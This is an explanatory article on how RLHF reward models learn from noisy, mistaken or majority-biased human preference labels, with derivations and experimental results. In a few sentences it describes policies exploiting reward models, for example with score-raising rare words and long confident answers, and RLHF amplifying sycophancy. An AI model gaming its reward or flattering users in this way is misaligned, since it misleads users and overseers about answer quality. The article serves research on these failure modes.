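# Reward models trained on noisy or majority-biased human feedback

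## From human comparisons to a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or clear. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives any answer to any prompt a single number, and developers train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. The AI model is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The people who compare or rate the answers are called annotators, though some papers call them labelers or evaluators.

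OpenAI established the standard recipe for RLHF with InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous. RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers also train models on worked examples, and on mathematics and coding problems where a program can check the result. RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For these, developers usually have only human judgements to go on, and those judgements contain careless mistakes, errors that many people share, and real differences of taste.

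### Collecting the comparisons

The process starts with a model that can already follow instructions. A developer gives it a prompt, draws two answers, and shows both to an annotator, who picks one. This recorded choice is a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the label records a preference for the second.

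Human feedback is collected as comparisons mainly because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. However, the resulting labels are only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

Many interfaces collect more than a choice between two answers. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie, and then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

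The other common format is the pointwise rating, in which an annotator scores each answer on its own, often from 1 to 5, or gives it a thumbs up or down. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, three to five annotators rate the helpfulness of each answer. A developer can train a reward model to predict the ratings directly, by minimising the squared error, or can convert them into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beats an answer rated 2. The conversion usually discards the size of the difference. Meta kept that information when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap in score where annotators had a stronger preference, but dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

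*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice at most one person usually labels each comparison, so nobody can tell from the data whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

### Fitting the reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves for ranking sports teams. It says that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

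P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, and to about 95% if it scores three points higher. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

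Training adjusts the reward model until the observed choices are as probable as possible under this formula. For each label, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the annotator's choice well above the other answer, and large when it scores it well below. With the chosen answer two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. With the scores level it is 0.69, and with the chosen answer two points behind it is 2.13. The labels that the model currently predicts worst therefore have the most influence on its scores. This is sensible if those labels are right, but if an annotator clicked on the wrong answer, training pushes the model to fit the mistake, because the formula treats every label as correct.

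The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that when only this new layer is trained, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, which are the language model's internal summary of each text.

The reward model relies heavily on those features because it has so few comparisons for each answer. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that also use the Bradley–Terry model. One leaderboard compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is far too few to estimate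 a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to use information from other answers with similar features. This lets it score answers it has never seen, but it also means that a wrong label affects more than the pair it belongs to, and that a mistake annotators repeat across many similar answers can look like a genuine pattern.

The formula also assumes that all annotators choose according to the same underlying scores, because its r has no index for the annotator. Xiao and colleagues give the classic counterexample from voting theory. If a third of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even though each annotator is consistent.

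### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to produce answers that score well. Pushing for the highest possible score tends to go badly, since the reward model is only an approximation and the policy can find answers that score well for bad reasons. Lambert mentions repeated rare words that happen to raise the score, and long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt x, training maximises

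average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers y − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy being trained and π₀ the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The weight τ sets the price of moving; a small τ means harder optimisation of the reward. (Notation varies. Lambert writes β for this weight, while some other authors use β for its inverse.)

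This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its score.

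The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the policy gives each answer. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. The trained policy then gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other at τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at τ = 0.1. If the reward model ranked the two answers in the wrong order, the policy at τ = 0.1 gives the worse one almost every time.

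In practice, training only approximates the formula, usually through many small updates on sampled answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits the policy to the preference labels without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues note that it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it does not avoid the problem of bad labels.

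Developers can also use a reward model without retraining anything. In best-of-N, the policy draws N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. N has the same role as τ in training. A single draw has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of answers by score, but with N = 100 the chance of returning such an answer is about 63%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both training and best-of-N as ways of shifting probability towards high-scoring answers. It shows that either method makes a fault more common if the fault is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

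Lambert reproduces an Anthropic experiment that shows the limits of optimising a policy against a reward model. Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This is a good test for the quirks of a single reward model, but a weak one for anything the annotators have in common, since both halves of the data would contain it.

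### Four reasons why annotators disagree

Suppose a user writes that they left cooked rice on the counter overnight, but that it will surely be fine if they reheat it properly. The rice may still be unsafe, because a common bacterium can leave a toxin in it that survives reheating. Several annotators compare pairs of answers to this prompt, and they do not all prefer the same answers. They might disagree for at least four reasons.

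One kind of labeling error is a random slip, in which an annotator means to choose one answer but clicks on the other. Slips are about equally likely on every pair. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that record the opposite of the true preference. When several people label the same pair, taking the majority label corrects most independent slips. If each of three annotators slips one time in ten, their majority is wrong less than 3% of the time.

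Other errors are concentrated on hard items. Suppose both answers tell the user to throw the rice away, but one gives the reason as bacteria that survive the heat and the other as the toxin. An annotator with no background in food safety is close to guessing. Sun and colleagues assume in their analysis that annotators get a label right at least half the time, and more often as the true gap in quality widens. The Bradley–Terry formula follows the same pattern, so it already allows for a fair number of "wrong" choices between answers of similar quality. It does not allow for as many where the gap is large but hard to see, as when an otherwise good answer gives a dangerous storage time in its fourth paragraph. Label error whose rate varies with the prompt and the answers is called instance-dependent noise. More votes help here too, but slowly. If annotators are right 55% of the time, a majority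 of three is right about 57% of the time.

The third possibility is a bias that most annotators share. One answer confirms that the rice is fine once it is steaming hot, and the other says no. The first answer is friendlier, and people like to hear that they are right. If seven in ten annotators prefer it, a majority vote among three will choose it 78% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 almost always will. Majority bias differs from the errors above because collecting more labels makes the wrong result more certain. Lambert lists several such biases that pass from preference data into finished models, including preferences for length, certain formatting, and answers that flatter the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that the learned reward reflects the preferences of the population that supplied the labels, so any systematic bias in those preferences will show up in the reward.

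Finally, annotators may disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they want different things. Both answers could be accurate, with one flatly telling the user to throw the rice away and the other explaining the risk and letting the user decide. A parent of small children might prefer the first, and someone who hates waste or dislikes being lectured might prefer the second.

Slips and errors on hard items can perhaps be treated as noise, because the labels still favour the correct answer on average. A shared bias also produces errors, but it shifts the average away from the correct answer. A difference in values is not an error. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of annotator disagreement, makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation, and a model can learn only the systematic part. The survey lists differences between individuals and between groups among the possible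 sources of variation, along with ambiguous texts and badly designed tasks.

The best evidence on how often tastes and values cause annotators to disagree comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and behind MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compare each pair. Annotators diverged on about 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, excluding pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause. More than 75% of the sampled disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. For example, one model used 356 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another used 53. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases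 and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

These figures are a strong reason not to treat every dissenting label as a mistake, but they do not show that mistakes are rare. The sorting relied on judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately well about it. More importantly, they looked only at pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the sample excluded any pair where everyone made the same mistake.

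The votes alone also cannot show which kind of disagreement a split represents. A four-to-one split on the rice prompt could mean that one person slipped, that four people believed a false answer because it was friendly, or that most people prefer blunt advice. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends partly on the annotators' role. They may be standing in for the designers, who can then overrule them at will. They may be providing evidence about some fact, in which case expertise counts. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Whether reheated rice is safe is plainly a question of evidence, and four uninformed votes should not outweigh one informed vote. How blunt an assistant should be looks more like a question for the public. Coyne recommends that designers put such questions to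 annotators separately, because annotators who are asked only which answer is better give both judgements in a single vote.

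## How often preference labels are wrong, and what random errors do

Preference datasets have no answer key, so researchers estimate how many labels are wrong by comparing them with labels from a second annotator or a more trusted source, such as an expert. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects such estimates from earlier work. Crowd workers who chose between chatbot answers to a standard set of questions disagreed with the more trusted source in 19% to 37% of cases. Labels from AI judges and reward models were about as unreliable, and the paper puts the usual range at 20% to 40%.

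Other papers report only how often annotators agree. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 comparisons, against a range of 60% to 75% that the paper gives for comparison. An agreement rate can be converted into an error rate, but only under strong assumptions. If two annotators each err with probability ε, independently of one another, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

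agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If two annotators make errors independently and at the same rate, 80% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, 75% to about 15%, and 60% to about 28%. The true error rate may be lower, because some disagreements are differences of taste, or higher, because annotators may tend to make the same mistakes, which count as agreement.

Checking how consistently each annotator scores similar prompts removes some of the effect of differences in taste between annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where one person had scored answers to two similar prompts in either the PRISM or the PluriHarms dataset. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator did so on roughly a third. Some of these differences may have been justified because the prompts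 were not identical, but the rates are high for people who are supposed to be reporting a stable preference.

### Whether annotators notice a wrong label

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would catch a wrong label if someone showed it to them. The test used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and then asks for the reasons behind it. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

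Wu gave 50 crowd workers 20 pairs of answers each from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had chosen it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant was choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

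The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that the answer was not the one they had picked. In 69 of the 200 cases, the written reasons fitted the answer the participant had actually chosen, and in another 71 they were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42 justifications clearly drew on the swapped-in answer. Nine participants who never objected described the swap in a later questionnaire. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both on screen.

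The 91% figure is not an error rate either, because participants made their own choices and Wu changed what they saw only afterwards. The experiment is better read as evidence that asking annotators to explain a choice is a poor way to find labels that software has recorded backwards. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after release.

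The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56% of pairs, and Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the dataset's annotators about 63% of the time. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset was already noise. If every disagreement were an error, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of 24% under the agreement formula, so the lower estimate makes sense only if many of the disagreements were about taste.

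Replacing the annotators with AI judges does not obviously help. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had picked the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But when openly pressed to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

### Whether a flagged label is an error

Software offers another way to look for wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool called Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab relies on a classifier trained on the labels, and flags those that the classifier confidently contradicts when it predicts items held out of its training. The results varied enormously:

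| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues use these estimates to decide how much data to leave out in SelectiveRM, their method for training on noisy labels. The estimates require a good deal of caution as measures of error because they show how predictable the labels are, and a label can be unpredictable without being wrong.

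The two high figures come from datasets of comparisons, and may be partly due to how Pan and colleagues prepared the data. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they appear to have treated each answer as a separate item labelled good or bad. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would then be labelled "bad", and Cleanlab might well flag it even though the annotator chose correctly. The other three datasets avoid this problem because they rate each answer individually. The SHP figure is also suspiciously close to one half, which is about how often a classifier guessing at random would contradict the labels.

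The low figures have the opposite weakness. If most annotators make the same mistake on the same sort of answer, the classifier learns the mistake and does not flag it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones and may fail where errors are systematic. A low figure also does not mean that annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues found frequent disagreement in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer.

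Even when Cleanlab is right that a label is unusual, the annotator may have made a mistake or simply had a different preference. One way to investigate is to reverse the suspect labels and see whether the reward model improves. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) did this with the 20% of pairs that had the lowest preference strength, a measure based on reward models' scores. Training on these pairs made the reward model noticeably worse, and reversing their labels improved its performance on held-out data. Reversing the labels should have made little difference if annotators had been evenly split on such pairs, so the original labels ran against the general pattern in the data.

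But the general pattern may only reflect what most annotators like. Suppose most annotators prefer gentle advice and a minority prefers blunt advice. Reversing the minority's labels would make the reward model better at predicting held-out labels, because most of those come from the majority, even though the minority's labels weren't mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort by people and AI models to clean preference data, separates objective preferences from potentially controversial ones. It concludes that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under strict annotation rules. Telling an error from a disagreement requires information beyond the label, such as a checkable fact or a second judgement by the same person.

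### Why random flips spare the ranking

The effect of purely random errors is much easier to work out. Suppose that annotators who make no slips would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a slip then reverses each recorded choice with probability ε, regardless of what the answers contain. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and does. Adding the two probabilities gives the share of labels that favour A:

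observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the consequence clearer:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below ½, the factor (1 − 2ε) is positive, so the observed share falls on the same side of 50% as p, and the better answer still gets most of the labels. At ε = ½, every pair splits evenly and the labels contain no information. Above ½, the ranking reverses.

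The score gap is less fortunate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(share / (1 − share)). Take p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2. The observed share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The same calculation for other values gives these gaps:

| True preference for A | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
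|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Random flips shrink wide reward gaps the most, because the observed share can never exceed 1 − ε. The gap behind a near-unanimous preference is 3.3 times as wide as the gap behind an 80% preference when no labels are flipped, but 1.8 times as wide when 20% are. A reward model trained on such labels would still rank a dangerous answer below a clumsy one, but the gap between their rewards would be too small.

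Smaller reward gaps affect the policy much as a larger KL penalty weight τ would. With τ = 0.1 and two answers that were equally likely before training, a gap of 1.39 makes the policy give the better answer about a million times as often as the worse one. A gap of 0.75 reduces that to about 1,900 times as often, a drop that hardly matters in practice. If every gap shrank in the same proportion, a developer could cancel the effect exactly by lowering τ, but wide gaps shrink more, so lowering τ cancels it only approximately.

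The larger effect of random errors is to increase the amount of data needed. For two closely matched answers, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed to tell which is better by 1/(1 − 2ε)². This means 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. In principle, the ranking can be recovered at any flip rate below one half, but a dataset of fixed size may be far too small to do so.

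### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

In the third experiment of the choice-blindness paper, Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and a version of Google's Gemma (2 billion) on HH-RLHF, after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. Wu repeated each condition with several random seeds and tested every model on 8,552 held-out pairs.

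The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the margin halves at 16% corruption for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders in line with the label, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and did not drop to chance until 50%. Confident correct predictions became rarer as corruption increased, but confident wrong ones did not become more common.

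This broadly matches the derivation. By the formula, a gap should halve at a flip rate between about 8% and 25%, depending on its initial width. DeBERTa falls within that range and Gemma outside it. The formula assumes that a reward model has unlimited data and reproduces the observed shares exactly, and a model trained in one pass over 160,800 pairs meets neither condition. With only two architectures, it is hard to say whether the difference between them comes from size or something else.

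*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported the same pattern. Reward models remained accurate until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, this shift brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, presumably because the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Accuracy looks more stable than it is because the test labels contain errors too. By the same derivation, if a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, measured accuracy changes by only half as much as true accuracy. Wu's other measurements also suggest more damage than the accuracy figures do. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa ordered 11% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted counterpart, and at 30% it ordered 20% differently. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29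 at 30% corruption. Random swaps cannot teach a model to favor long answers, so the increase probably reflects a tendency that has more effect when the labels are less informative.

Wu then checked whether the weaker signal matters when a system uses the reward model to choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a separate language model wrote 64 answers, and each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64 (best-of-N). Wu then scored the selected answers with the uncorrupted reward model. On that measure, selecting with a model trained on uncorrupted labels gained 0.335 points over taking an answer at random. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose with N, because the best of 64 scores cannot be lower than the best of the first 32. A developer who watched only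 those scores would see steady progress even where there was none. Because the uncorrupted model was itself trained on HH-RLHF, the results show how far the corrupted models' choices departed from its own, and people might have judged the answers differently.

Gao and colleagues had measured the effect on a trained policy two years earlier, with models that are small by current standards. They treated the labels of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, flipped a controlled share of them, and trained a much smaller language model on the result using direct preference optimisation. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. While the flip rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly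 at a flip rate of 45%, and did harm at 50%. This accelerating decline fits the data requirement worked out above, which rises slowly at first and then very steeply.

### Errors on easy and hard pairs

Wu also swapped labels selectively, either on the 30% of training pairs with the widest margin, where one answer was clearly better, or on the 30% with the narrowest. The signal stayed largely intact when the easy pairs were swapped but was nearly destroyed when the hard pairs were. In the latter case, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Wu attributes this to close calls contributing most to what the reward model learns. If so, this is a problem, because annotators are also most likely to err on close calls.

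This may not hold in general. Wu reversed every label among the hard pairs, whereas real annotators who cannot tell two answers apart would get about half of them right. Gao and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which errors become more common as the true scores get closer, and found about the same harm as from uniform flips at the same overall rate. *Secrets of RLHF* reports the opposite effect, since its reward model improved when researchers reversed the labels with the lowest preference strength. The papers may conflict partly because they measure preference strength differently, and Wu does not explain how the margins were calculated, so it seems safest to treat the question as open for now.

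### Why "50% noise" means different things

These experiments are hard to compare because papers define the noise rate differently. Wu reverses labels, so 50% noise leaves no information. Other researchers replace labels with random ones. If they replace a share q of binary labels with coin tosses, half of the tosses match the original label, so only q/2 of the labels are flipped. "50% noise" then means a flip rate of 25%, and it takes 100% noise to remove all the information.

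Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a version of the second definition in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Their reward model learns from graded comparisons on a seven-level scale, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). To simulate careless annotators, they replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. Three of the seven lie on the opposite side of zero from any preference, so each replacement has a 43% chance of reversing it. The table converts their noise levels to reversal rates and gives the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

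| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

In the last row, equal numbers of labels are right and wrong and the rest are ties, so the reward model has nothing to learn from them. In the middle rows, the reward model withstands a good deal of random error, but its loss of accuracy is clearer than Wu found at similar flip rates. Cleaner test labels may partly explain this, though the data, models and training loss also differ.

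Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. Accuracy was still 84.6% when they did this to every label. The shifts cancel out on average, so they don't create a shared bias, despite the name. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The result therefore shows robustness to careless grading of how much better an answer is, but it is little evidence about errors that all lean in the same direction. Accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% across the different amounts of shift, with no clear trend, so the four-point drop in the second row of the table is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

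*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a third definition in studying how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers in place of human annotators. In the noiseless version, the label always went to the answer with the higher score. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

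This is the mildest kind of noise in any of these experiments, because the standard loss already assumes that annotators will sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. The reward model uses how often they do so to estimate whether the gap between two answers is one point or five. Unlike slips, these "wrong" choices do not shrink the score gaps. They only increase the amount of data the reward model needs.

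The results agree with this. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to select answers, and recorded the highest true reward each reached. The gain followed a straight line in √(log M) both with and without noise. For the smallest model, the share of variation the line explained (R²) fell from 99% without noise to 95% with it. R² measures only how well the line fits, so it does not show how much the noise lowered the reward at each point. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%, so making up for noise by collecting more labels takes a very large number of them.

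### When the flips are not random

The whole derivation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to what the answers contain. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) directly compares random errors with errors that depend on the answers. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation, ordered 63.3% of test pairs correctly with the original labels. Accuracy was 62.9% with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and 57.0% with 40%. When the flips depended on the length of the answers, flipping only 10% of the labels reduced accuracy to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. A reward model can learn a rule about length from such errors because they follow a pattern, which random errors lack.

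Human annotators can be less accurate than random guessing. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human judgements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, a task where the true reward is known. In two datasets, the labels contradicted that reward 55% and 60% of the time. Occasional mistakes cannot produce a rate above one half, so the annotators must have been responding, fairly consistently, to something other than the reward.

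## How a reward model comes to repeat the majority

The annotators who judged the simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward on more than half of the pairs. A reward model trained on their labels would learn whatever they were responding to, because the training loss compares its scores only with those labels. Given enough data, the best-fitting scores reflect how the annotators' votes split.

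### How votes become a score gap

Suppose that many annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 80% of them choose A. The reward model needs a single gap between the two scores, d = r(A) − r(B). Each vote for A adds −log σ(d) to the loss and each vote for B adds −log σ(−d), so the average loss is

L(d) = −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.8. The loss therefore falls as long as the model predicts less than 80% support for A, and rises once it predicts more. It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8. For any vote share p, the same steps give the log-odds formula used in the previous section:

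d = ln(p / (1 − p))

An 80/20 vote for A over B produces a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39, and an average loss of 0.50. A gap of 3 would raise the loss to 0.65, because the votes for B would add more loss. Reversing the gap to −1.39 would raise it to 1.33.

This calculation does not depend on whether A is the better answer. If 80% of annotators choose the friendly answer that says steaming hot rice is safe, a reward model that scores the true answer higher has the larger loss, and training moves it towards scoring the false one higher. The gap is also 1.39 if 80% of people prefer blunt advice, or if everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake one time in five.

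If a pair has only one vote and each answer's score can be set independently, no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, similar pairs share features, so their votes jointly determine the gap. If answers like A win 80% of those votes, the gap should settle near 1.39.

Sharing features can also distort the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on reward learning as a form of voting, describes a proof that a reward model with fixed features and a linear final layer can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. This happens when the weights that fit most other comparisons get this one wrong. The vote-share formula is therefore exact only for a model flexible enough to fit every pair.

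### From a vote share to near-unanimity

The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ). Putting the vote-share gap into it gives

odds of A against B after training = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

For an 80/20 vote, the trained policy gives A with these probabilities:

| Starting probability of A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |
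| 10% | 31% | 64% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and reports that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio of votes to a power between 10 and 100. If the model starts out equally likely to choose A or B, a 51/49 split in favor of A gives A a probability of 60% at τ = 0.1 and 98% at τ = 0.01.

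In the first row of the table, a model that imitates annotators' choices gives A 80% of the time, reproducing their errors too, while a model that only maximises the score always gives A, because B scores 1.39 points lower. A later section describes an imitation agent that copied a biased majority. Standard RLHF lies between these two models, and is very close to the second when τ is small.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the vote split. If everyone prefers A and the votes for B are mistakes, the policy should give A almost every time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, where much of the disagreement may be random. In that case, optimising hard works like taking a majority vote. But if the split reflects taste, a fifth of people almost never get the answer they prefer. And if A is friendly but false, a policy that would have been wrong 80% of the time is now almost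 always wrong.

The formula describes the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Many also rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a given τ. Still, trained models seem to move towards that end point. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, a model trained with direct preference optimisation often gave the doctor the same name and relation to the patient.

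### Preference collapse

The second and third rows of the table show that the result also depends on the starting policy. At τ = 1, the trained policy reproduces the votes only if the starting policy gives both answers equally often. If the starting policy gives A 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 31% of the time, even though the reward model matches the 80/20 vote exactly.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues attribute this bias to the KL penalty, which passes on the starting policy's tendencies. They call the extreme case preference collapse, where the policy ignores minority preferences almost entirely. In their analysis, this happens when the starting policy already gives one of two answers almost all of the probability. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance does not remove the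 bias.

The researchers drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, to see how often starting policies are this lopsided. The starting policy's relative probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a short answer is usually far more probable than a long one.

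This probably overstates how lopsided the policies are in the views they express. There are many more possible long answers than short ones, and a view that appears in a thousand wordings can be common even if each wording is rare.

The two effects can also favour different people. With a small τ, the policy exaggerates the majority's preference. The starting policy matters more when τ is near 1, and the answer most annotators preferred may then lose out.

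### Matching the vote shares

Xiao and colleagues propose a different target, preference matching, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). For two answers, this is exactly the vote share. To reach it, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for improbable answers, so that training maximises

average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x) over the policy's answers y

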